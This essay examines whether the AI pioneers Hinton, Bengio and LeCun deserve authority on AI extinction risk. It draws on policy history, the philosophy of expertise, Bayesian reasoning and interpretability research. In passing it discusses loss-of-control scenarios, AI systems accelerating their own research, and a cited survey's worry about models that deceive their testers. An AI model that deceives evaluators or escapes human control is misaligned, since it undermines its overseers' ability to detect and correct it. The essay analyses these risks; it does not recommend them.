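When Bengio gives his own opinion, he can weigh the evidence as he thinks best and leave out objections he finds unconvincing, but as chair of the panel he had to publish a text that described them. The 2025 edition records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others regard it as fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio is more alarmed in his own writing. Politicians misread the report if they cite it as proof that scientists expect catastrophe or dismiss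 it as Bengio's personal opinion.

A panel can still be wrong. The 96 experts read much of the same research and discussed it with one another, so their judgements were not fully independent. The chair also influences who writes and what the main messages emphasise. But a panel makes it harder for one person's mistake or temperament to go unnoticed.

Governments did not have to act on the findings. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The United States also withheld support from the 2026 edition of the report.

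### California's SB 1047

The three pioneers came closest to a direct contest over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

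Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and in August 2024 they joined Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Wiener's press releases described the two pioneers as "godfathers of AI" and the most cited researchers in the field. In a statement supporting the bill, Hinton said that when he was training early versions of AI's algorithms forty years before, nobody, including him, had foreseen how far AI would come. That admission is a reasonable argument for precaution, though it doesn't support his authority as a forecaster.

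The bill's opponents also had eminent scientists to quote. LeCun argued that the bill rested on imaginary dangers and that developers would stop releasing their models if they were liable for what other people did with them, which would harm open models most. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill too, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as California's leading AI academic. Li had created ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 contest that made Hinton's students famous, and journalists often call her the "godmother of AI".

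The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it would burden harmless uses of large models while missing dangerous small ones. In his veto message he agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not adopt LeCun's view of the danger. He asked Li and two other academics to help design a better approach.

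Their group reported in June 2025, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It leaves out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the broad duty to prevent disasters. Some of its provisions resemble requests in an open letter of October 2023. According to Toronto Life, Hinton and 23 other experts asked governments in that letter to make companies report dangerous behaviour by AI and to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted leading AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, but SB 53 has no similar requirement.

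### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Hinton attended a closed meeting at the US Capitol and, according to the Greek edition of HuffPost, said there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI. On 28 September more than 20 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the next round. Stan (2026) summarises their argument in *The window for action may close*. They argue that this could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare before it begins.

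Their main evidence came from inside the companies. Anthropic's figures showed that the AI-written share of the code it approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were also authors and could see this kind of work at first hand. The headline nevertheless put Hinton and Bengio first and called the others "AI lab scientists".

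In October Hinton joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). On 13 November he spoke to the leaders of the EU's 27 member states in Dublin, at their first summit on AI. He and Mensch were the only outside speakers. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier" and Mensch the standard-bearer for European independence in AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported Hinton's warning about what would happen if people could not control AI.

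Hinton had the attention of 27 governments, but mostly for a conversation about how Europe could build more AI. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) reported that António Costa, the president of the European Council, had announced a discussion of competitiveness, technological independence and international cooperation on governance, in that order. A plan for seven huge data centres was held up by a dispute over the EU budget. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) described how even that agenda had to compete with the war for the leaders' attention. The meeting was informal, so it could not adopt laws.

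In Washington the resistance was more open. That September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The official was answering Coxon, but Hinton and Bengio make much the same claim. Coxon had about three years' experience in AI research and no famous invention, yet his post passed 150 million views.

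### The complaint from Canada

Some Canadian business leaders think the pioneers have had too much influence. In *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, a column in The Logic, Patriquin (2025) quotes Nicole Janssen, who blames Hinton and Bengio for Canada's slow adoption of AI. Janssen co-founded an AI consultancy and sits with Bengio on an 11-member council that advises the government. Patriquin also quotes Rebecca Finlay, the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who values the two men's work but thinks they leave too little room for people who could lead on other aspects of innovation.

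In April 2023, Patriquin heard Bengio say that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years. More than two years later this had not happened, and Patriquin thinks exaggeration does more harm when it comes from a Turing Award winner. Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn of significant risks in their fields, and that AI must be trustworthy if the industry is to keep growing.

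The evidence that the warnings slowed adoption is thin. Patriquin cites a 2025 KPMG survey that put Canada near the bottom of the countries it covered for AI training and literacy, but he allows that this may be a coincidence. People in countries that ranked higher have also heard Hinton and Bengio. Janssen could answer that the two men are far more prominent in Canada. Testing that would require asking Canadian firms why they had not adopted AI and comparing their answers with those of similar firms elsewhere. Janssen herself says that people come to study in Canada because of Hinton and Bengio, so their reputation has brought the industry some of its workers. Patriquin describes the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, as "positively bullish" about the technology.

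### Did the pioneers change what governments decided?

The pioneers' reputations got them invitations. Trudeau would not have spent an evening with an unknown professor who had the same worries. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that people also listened to Hinton because experts seldom change sides in public, and that it was impossible to ignore when the most influential person in the field did.

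Showing that the pioneers changed decisions is much harder, because that requires knowing what governments would have done without them. The UN advisory body, the AI Act and Bill C-27 were all planned or proposed before Hinton's first warning. In other cases, politicians may have made up their minds and then looked for a famous scientist who agreed. Wiener quoted Hinton and Bengio because they supported his bill, and Pelosi quoted Li because Li opposed it. Some of the stories about private meetings also come from Hinton or from admiring profiles. Drafts of the Canadian code from before and after his dinner with Trudeau would be better evidence than anyone's recollection of it.

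The veto of SB 1047 shows that support from two Turing Award winners was not enough to get the bill signed. Their support may still have had an effect, since some legislators may have voted for the bill because of it, and SB 53 might not exist if SB 1047 had failed earlier. The veto cannot be attributed to LeCun's reputation either, because several of the world's richest companies also opposed the bill.

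Bengio's work on the EU code of practice and the *International AI Safety Report* is the best evidence of influence, because he helped write documents that governments and companies use. His fame helped him get those jobs, but it was not much help during the months he spent negotiating drafts with people who could reject his wording.

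## The argument from credit to authority

Trudeau invited Hinton to dinner because of his reputation. Whether Trudeau also had good reason to move his estimate of the danger towards Hinton's is a separate question, which people who quote the pioneers seldom argue. Romero came close to doing so in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* (2023), written the week Hinton's departure from Google became news. Romero ranked Hinton's claims "among the most valued due to his expertise and authority" and contrasted him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for much longer but was, in Romero's opinion, neither an AI expert nor nearly as respected.

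### Four premises and how each could fail

Spelled out in full, the reasoning behind such remarks has four premises:

1. This person originated the technique.
2. Whoever originates a technique understands it unusually well.
3. Understanding the technique is what judging its extinction risk mainly requires.
4. This person judges the risk sincerely and without distorting interests.

Therefore, this person's judgement gives others a reason to believe it.

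The argument provides only one reason, which others may outweigh, so it can apply to both Hinton and LeCun. A listener who accepts the premises for both men has a reason to worry from Hinton and a reason not to from LeCun.

The premise about origination fails if somebody else had the idea first, and rivals have tried to show this for all three pioneers. Romero grants that Hinton invented neither neural networks nor backpropagation, but still considers him the living person who has influenced AI most. This concession weakens the argument only slightly, because originating a technique matters here only as a sign of understanding it. A man who spent decades getting backpropagation to work may understand it as well as whoever first wrote it down.

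The premise about understanding fails if inventors know no more about today's systems than the thousands of engineers who now build them. Even if they know more, this doesn't make them authorities on risk if the risk depends mostly on other things, such as how companies compete and whether governments intervene. Similarly, a chemist who understands combustion perfectly can't predict how many houses will burn down next year.

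Money, loyalty to an employer or pride in one's life's work could each make the premise about interests false, even if the person is honest. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Among the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

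Hinton's resignation from Google, which many people take as proof that he had no such interest, involved less sacrifice than the popular story suggests. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could speak freely to The New York Times. Still, from then on he had no employer to please.

Romero himself objects that Hinton is worried "not because he knows, but because he doesn't know". If so, Hinton's expertise supports a narrower conclusion than the one people usually draw. A layperson can reasonably take an expert's word that nobody can yet explain or reliably predict what neural networks do, but that doesn't establish whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%.

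### Epistemic authority and its neighbours

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) compares several philosophical definitions of epistemic authority. The most useful one here defines it as a relation between two people. A is an epistemic authority for S in a domain D, at a time t and with respect to some good such as true belief, if and only if S truly believes that A is in a substantially better position than S to obtain that good. "Truly believes" means that S must believe A is better placed and must be right about it. "Substantially" excludes small differences, so Jäger would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

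On this definition, whether someone is an authority on AI depends on the audience and can change over time. Hinton may be an authority for a television viewer but not for a researcher who has spent ten years studying how AI systems might escape control. He may also have gained or lost authority since 2015.

A person can have influence just because people believe he is an expert. Goldman distinguishes an expert, who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions, from a "reputational expert", whom many people believe to be an expert whether or not he is.

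Political authority is different again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people reasons for belief, while a practical authority issues directives that give them reasons for action. On one common account, political authority is the power to impose duties. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047 regardless of how much he knew about neural networks. Hinton had no such power, and a legislator could accept everything he said about the danger and still think the bill was a poor remedy.

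The right to speak requires no knowledge at all. Hinton, LeCun and a teenager with a blog may all publish their opinions on extinction.

Friedrich Hayek said in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (Hayek, 1974) that the prize gives an economist an authority that nobody in economics should have, because economists mainly influence politicians, journalists and the public. He thought this was not a problem in the natural sciences, where a scientist's fellow experts "will soon cut him down to size if he exceeds his competence". Hinton's Nobel is in physics, but his warnings reach the same laymen Hayek had in mind. Physicists are not qualified to correct him about extinction, and the AI researchers who try disagree among themselves.

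Some philosophers think people should do more than lean towards an authority's view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* describes Linda Zagzebski's theory that the authority's belief replaces the listener's other reasons on the matter. Jäger objects that a layperson may have good reasons which the authority never considered. He retells the story of Bocheński, a trainee pilot who had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but the instructor had apparently not heard his reasons, which may have been good.

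Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's belief is even harder to defend for AI risk, because Hinton and LeCun disagree and nobody can adopt both their beliefs. *Making sense of epistemic authority*, a 2025 article, questions whether experts' opinions bind anyone. But the argument from credit requires only the weaker claim that an expert's opinion is evidence, which a listener weighs with everything else he knows.

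### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject might justifiably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to assess them, signs of the experts' interests or biases, and their track records.

Novices can seldom check an expert's arguments step by step, but they can watch how experts deal with each other's objections. Goldman counts it as a modest sign that one expert knows more if that expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does. He warns that a quick, polished answer may show only practice in debating. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes an interview in which the *New Statesman* asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his position. Hinton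 replied that LeCun thinks it is rubbish, and that everything depends on whether ChatGPT understands what it says. LeCun believes that understanding the world requires acting on it physically. Hinton called that "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. This is a good reply about understanding, but a listener could agree that ChatGPT understands what it says and still doubt that its successors will kill everyone.

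A prize is a kind of appraisal. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of their discipline. A credential is therefore most reliable within the discipline the certifiers know. No jury has certified anyone's skill at estimating the chance of extinction, and it is hard to see how one could.

The prize also recognizes a success, so it has some bearing on track record, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, most people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there that day will be able to see who was right. He also gives weight to technological feats such as landing a spacecraft on the moon, because there are so many wrong ways to attempt them that success is unlikely to be luck. Deep learning is a similar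 feat. The pioneers picked methods that worked when many of their colleagues expected those methods to fail, which is strong evidence that they know how to build neural networks. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, and if that forecast came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Their smaller predictions about AI are easier to check.

Winning a prize does not rule out bias. It may add a little, since a laureate could enjoy thinking that his invention will decide the fate of humanity.

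Goldman also separates the primary questions in a field from secondary ones about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. In his strong sense, an expert must be largely right about the primary questions. Hinton and LeCun contradict each other on extinction risk, so they can't both be experts on it in that sense. Both could be experts in a weaker sense if each knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly, but their prizes establish only that they know neural networks.

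*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can use criteria like Goldman's to reach a better-justified judgement. The doubt is reasonable for AI risk, where a layperson must decide who is an expert before counting how many experts agree. Goldman himself calls the novice's situation "often daunting".

### Walton's critical questions

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, approaches the same problem from the study of everyday argument. He accepts that it is reasonable to conclude that a claim is true because an expert in the subject says so, provided that the conclusion stays open to challenge, and he gives six questions for challenging it. If someone asks one of them and gets no adequate answer, the argument lapses until they get one.

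| Walton's question | Applied to Hinton on extinction | Does his prize help? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is he as an expert? | Yes, on neural networks |
| Field | Does the claim belong to his field? | No, that is the point in dispute |
| Opinion | What exactly did he assert? | No |
| Trustworthiness | Is he personally reliable, honest and unbiased? | Very little |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree with him? | No, LeCun has the same award |
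| Backup evidence | What evidence is his claim based on? | No |

The opinion question often matters with Hinton, though it looks trivial. In 2023 an interviewer asked him to put a number on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes his answer, which was somewhere between zero and 100 per cent. He laughed, then said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. People who quote only those two words make it look as if he gave an estimate, when he had declined to.

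None of the four premises addresses the questions about consistency and backup evidence. So even if Hinton is an unbiased inventor with a deep understanding of exactly the right subject, a listener could reasonably remain unpersuaded if equally qualified people disagree or if Hinton has little evidence.

Walton borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that is useful when one of these challenges succeeds. Suppose an object looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You no longer have a good reason to think the object is red, but you haven't learned that it is some other colour. Pollock called this kind of challenge an undercutter. A rebutter, by contrast, gives a reason to think the claim is false. Most attacks on the pioneers' authority are undercutters. If Hinton turned out to be badly biased, his warning would lose its value as evidence, but his bias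 wouldn't be a reason to think AI is any less dangerous.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that appeals to experts are weak even when they pass such tests. He cites research in which experts' judgements under uncertainty were not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and experts were prone to much the same biases. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Walton objects that Mizrahi considers only the bare inference from "an expert says so" and ignores the further premises that strengthen it.

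Mizrahi's evidence is a problem for predictions of extinction, which are judgements under extreme uncertainty. It matters less when Hinton describes how a network learns. But a poor average record would make experts' opinions less informative, not necessarily worthless, and probability theory can express how informative an opinion is.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and then hears an expert warn that it will. How much the warning should change her estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would give it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that he would give it if the claim were false. If she thinks he would warn in 75% of cases where extinction is coming and 25% of cases where it isn't, the ratio is 75/25, or 3.

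By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. One warning makes them 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

For a second expert, she has to ask how much his warning adds once she has heard the first. Goldman works this out for two experts X and Y who both believe a hypothesis H. Their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

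If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. A disciple who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds none if he is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement supports X's view only if Y is more likely to disagree when X is wrong than when X is right.

| What the listener hears | Odds | Probability |
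|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One warning | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two warnings, the second fully dependent on the first | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two warnings, the second adding a ratio of only 1.5 | 4.5 to 19 | 19% |
| Two fully independent warnings | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| One warning and one independent dismissal with a ratio of 1/3 | 1 to 19 | 5% |

If LeCun's opinion is as informative as Hinton's and independent of it, his dismissal of the risk exactly cancels Hinton's warning. A tenth interview in which Hinton repeats that warning adds no independent evidence, so it should not change the estimate of the risk, although it may well change how viewers feel.

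The ratio of 3 is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. If Hinton's temperament would lead him to warn in 75% of cases whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 5%. Her conclusion also depends on her starting point. Someone who starts at 0.1% and gives Hinton's warning the same weight, a ratio of 3, reaches only 0.3%, so two people can respect him equally and still disagree widely about the risk.

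The example also simplifies Hinton's claim. He gives a probability rather than a prediction, so an attentive listener would ask how likely he is to name a figure like 10% to 20% if extinction is coming, and how likely he is to name it if extinction isn't coming.

### How independent are Hinton and Bengio?

Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. The second expert may reach the belief by a separate route, such as their own experiment, or may hear the first expert's reasons, look hard for objections and find none that works.

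Bengio seems to have done some of the latter. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him saying in 2023 that he had spent weeks asking people to "convince me that we shouldn't worry", because he would be much happier, and that nobody had succeeded. Before Hinton went public, Bengio had also signed the letter calling for a pause, so he was not simply following Hinton's lead. LeCun worked with both men and came to the opposite conclusion, which is further evidence that the pioneers don't just copy one another.

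Even so, Hinton and Bengio are far from fully independent. They spent their careers in the same small field, and ChatGPT surprised them both. Each relies heavily on the argument about instrumental goals, which Bostrom and others had published years earlier. If that argument contains a mistake, both warnings fail. Goldman thinks people in one field so often absorb the same third person's ideas that a novice should not presume they are independent. A second warning, from Bengio, is probably worth more than 1 and clearly less than 3. The 1.5 in the table is a guess, but it is closer to the truth than either extreme.

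Agreement from an opponent would be more informative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, had often clashed with Hinton. In *AI risks, short-term and long* (Marcus), he reports that he and Hinton still differ on technical details but have "very much converged" on the view that AI poses serious risks. Marcus is unlikely to have adopted an opinion because it was Hinton's. However, he had access to the same public arguments, and someone can believe in serious risk without believing that extinction is at all probable.

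Hinton's best-known figure is 10% to 20%, but in 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50% and that he gave the lower figure to take account of the opinions of everybody he knew. Those people presumably include LeCun, so a listener who averages Hinton's 10% to 20% with LeCun's near-zero is counting LeCun twice. For independent evidence, she would do better to use Hinton's own estimate, which is more alarming and which he trusts less.

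### A name as evidence and as a means of persuasion

Shortly after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, someone posted a question on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write: *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He asked whether readers thought Hinton's worry was strong evidence of danger or mentioned Hinton because his worry persuaded the public and elites. The questioner had changed his opinion very little in response to either Hinton or LeCun, and suspected that most people valued Hinton for outreach.

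Several people who replied agreed. One called Hinton "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and conceded that this was not a very rational argument, but thought it even less rational to dismiss an idea because it had low status. Another said Hinton's worry could count as evidence because he might have seen unreleased models at Google. Such private information would be a reason to defer to him, but Hinton left Google in 2023, and the reasons he gives in public don't depend on it.

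A speaker uses Hinton's name as evidence when it changes the speaker's own estimate of AI risk, and as persuasion when trying to change someone else's. The same sentence can do both. A safety researcher can honestly recommend Hinton to the public while ignoring his risk estimate in her own work, since he may be an authority for them but not for her. She misleads them if she lets them give his name more weight than she thinks they should, or leaves out information that would reduce that weight.

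The campaign page makes such an omission. It quotes eleven alarmed researchers and introduces many of them by their prizes, inventions or citation counts. It gives Hinton's figure above 50% but not the lower one he prefers to give in public. It mentions LeCun once, as a co-winner of Bengio's Turing Award, which adds to the list's prestige, but omits his opinion. The compilers could have found eleven alarmed experts in a large field whether the danger was great or small, so the list alone is weak evidence. *Will AI kill everyone?*, a forum post that also introduces the three men by their award, reports LeCun's dismissal alongside the other two men's warnings.

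Zagzebski's theory suggests a way to distinguish citing Hinton as evidence from using his name to persuade. She holds that deference doesn't depend on the content of the belief, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the listener would have had reason to believe the opposite too. Anyone who cites Hinton as evidence today should therefore accept that his earlier view, that the danger was decades away, was evidence of safety when he held it. People who would have ignored him then, and would stop citing him if he changed his mind tomorrow, are using his name to persuade.

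One contributor to the LessWrong discussion defended a much weaker claim, that Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" rather than evidence that the worry is correct. Hinton has deep technical knowledge, seems sane, is very clever and has no obvious stake in frightening people, so it is hard to argue that only people who don't understand AI are afraid of it. One counterexample is enough to refute that generalisation, even if LeCun disagrees with Hinton.

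This claim depends on far less than the four premises. Hinton has to understand neural networks and mean what he says, but he doesn't have to be good at estimating the probability of extinction. The claim can still affect what people believe. Someone who put the chance at one in a million because he assumed that every competent researcher dismissed the idea no longer has a reason for so low a number, and will have to look at the arguments to find another. By the same reasoning, LeCun's lack of concern shows that a person can understand neural networks very well and not be afraid.

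## What building a technique teaches its builder

People who argue from credit to authority assume that those who originate a technique understand it unusually well. This is a version of what philosophers call maker's knowledge, the much older idea that we know best what we have made ourselves.

### Maker's knowledge

Floridi, in *A Defence of Constructionism*, traces the idea from Francis Bacon onwards and quotes Thomas Hobbes's statement of it. Hobbes thought that people could prove things in geometry because they draw the lines and figures, and in politics because they make the state. They did not make natural bodies, so they can only observe the effects and work out what the causes may be. According to Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, Giambattista Vico, an early eighteenth-century Italian philosopher, argued against Descartes that knowledge has more to do with making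 than with theorising.

Plato took the opposite view in the *Republic*, arguing that a horseman knows reins and bits better than the craftsmen who make them, because he knows how they perform in use. Floridi finds this implausible and suggests testing it the next time a car breaks down. A mechanic will certainly be more help with a stalled engine than a driver. But the driver can better judge whether the car is tiring to drive on long journeys, so which of them knows the car better depends on the question.

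In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth shows King Thamus his new invention, writing. Thamus replies that one person can invent an art but another must judge whether it is harmful or useful, and that Theuth's affection for writing has misled him. Someone could say that affection has misled LeCun too. Affection can't explain the opinion of Hinton and Bengio, who warn against what they helped to make. Thamus's first point still applies to them, because inventing a thing and judging its effects are different skills.

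Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, gives a more exact account of how a maker knows something. Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee and knows it is sweet because she deliberately made it so. Bob has to taste it or ask her to learn the same fact.

The pioneers have a good deal of this knowledge. LeCun knows without testing that a convolutional network can find an edge in any corner of an image, because he designed it to do so. He and the others also know about the designs they tried and abandoned, which users of the finished product may never hear about.

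But Alice's advantage covers only what she intended. She can't know whether Bob will like the coffee just from having put the sugar in. In Floridi's other example, she can't know who will win a chess game just from having moved a pawn.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and Evans, in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, describe two kinds of expertise, neither of which requires having invented anything. Contributory expertise is enough skill to do original work in a field. Interactional expertise is enough understanding to discuss the field competently with those who do. Harry Collins, a sociologist, acquired interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. He came to be able to argue with them about their detectors, though he could not build one.

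In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) conjecture that a purely interactional expert could in principle pass any test of language alone as well as a practitioner. If so, a person needn't train large language models to judge them well. But Collins and Evans also suggest that such expertise decays or becomes distorted without continued contact with practitioners.

All three pioneers have contributory expertise in neural network methods, but they are closer to interactional experts on building today's largest language models. Neither Hinton nor Bengio works for a company that trains these models, and LeCun's own research at Meta was mostly on alternatives. They are unusually good interactional experts, though, since they know the mathematics and taught some of the people who build the models. Bengio also contributes to safety research.

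The pioneers' older skills help them assess AI risk. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, call skill that carries over from one specialism to another "technical referred expertise". They think it carries over only if the person has at least interactional expertise in the new field, meaning the ability to follow its specialists' conversation. A reviewer in Physics World objected to Collins and Evans that a physicist from a different field would judge a technical paper better than a sociologist who had merely learned to talk to the specialists. The pioneers do well on either view, because they have technical training like the physicist's and can follow the specialists' conversation.

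*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, apparently from 2023, gives the pioneers the weight of general deep learning experts. On the details of current models, it places them behind the researchers who build those models.

### Why designing the learning rule does not reveal what is learned

Even the people who build current models don't have Alice's kind of knowledge about them. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Hinton rejected an interviewer's suggestion that people had designed these systems. He said that he and his colleagues had designed the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then produced complicated networks from data, and nobody really understands how those networks work.

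A very small network shows how this can happen. It reads two thermometers in the same room, x₁ and x₂, and reports the temperature as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two thermometers always agree during training, so the output is (w₁ + w₂) times the true temperature, and the error disappears when the weights add up to 1. The learning rule shifts each weight according to its effect on the error. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal, both weights always shift by the same amount.

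Now two engineers train the network with the same rule and the same data, but from different random starting weights.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Change during training | +0.1 each | +0.1 each |
| Final weights | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Output when both thermometers read 20° | 20° | 20° |
| Output when the second breaks and reads 0° | 18° | 2° |

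Both networks pass every test in which the thermometers agree. An engineer who understands the learning rule can prove in advance that the weights will add up to 1, which is maker's knowledge. But she can't work out from the rule alone which thermometer her network relies on. She has to look at the final weights, or break a thermometer and see how the output changes.

Looking at the weights is enough to understand a network that has only two, but not networks that are larger yet still tiny by modern standards. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers gave the networks pairs of numbers and the right answers. At first the networks fitted these examples but failed on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to get the new ones right as well.

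The researchers had chosen the learning rule, but they had to take the trained network apart to find out what it was doing. It had turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, though nobody had given it any trigonometry.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that networks trained on the same examples could learn a different method if the settings or starting weights changed slightly. They called the familiar method Clock and the new one Pizza, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 + 4 and 1 + 6 both make 7, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3.5. The sum 9 + 10 also makes 7, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 9.5. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one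 line through the centre, and the line gives the answer. The midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre, so the method needs a dial with an odd number of hours. Some networks used both methods at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different methods networks learn for this task. If that is right, what networks learn is more regular than it first seemed. Even so, reaching this explanation of addition took years of work on trained networks, and backpropagation was already decades old when that work began.

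Large models are much harder to understand. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic's researchers separated out more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

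Research on this problem, called interpretability, has advanced since then but hasn't solved it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey with Bengio as a senior adviser, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They aren't sure that current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its testers.

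An originator of deep learning therefore knows, from building the technique, how networks learn in general. But the warnings about extinction depend on what particular networks have learned or will learn, which the originator has to investigate like anyone else.

### Knowing that nobody understands

Hinton's admission of ignorance could count in his favour because, unlike a layperson, he can tell whether he doesn't understand a neural network because of gaps in his own knowledge or because science can't yet explain it. He can tell partly because he has seen researchers succeed in understanding a small network. In the 1980s he and his colleagues trained one on statements about family trees, such as that Mary has mother Victoria. Given the first person and the relationship, it had to predict the second person. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI,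 he recalls that they could then look at the numbers the network had learned for each person and recognise nationality, generation and branch of the family. Barez and colleagues treat his 1986 work as a forerunner of interpretability.

Hinton's statement that nobody can do the same for the whole of a large model is expert testimony. It refutes the common reassurance that a computer can only do what its programmers told it to do.

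That doesn't settle how large the danger is. Amodei points out that opacity makes it hard both to rule out dangerous behaviour and to find definitive evidence that the risk exists. He sympathises both with people who find the theoretical arguments for the risk compelling and with those who find them "laughably unconvincing".

People can also predict things they don't understand in detail. Hinton told CBS News that we know no more about what goes on in a complicated network than about what goes on in a brain. Yet drivers who have never met can predict one another's behaviour well enough to share a motorway, because they have long experience of other people. Developers have no such experience of a model they finished training last month. They can test it, but the thermometer example shows the limits of a test that leaves out the situation that matters.

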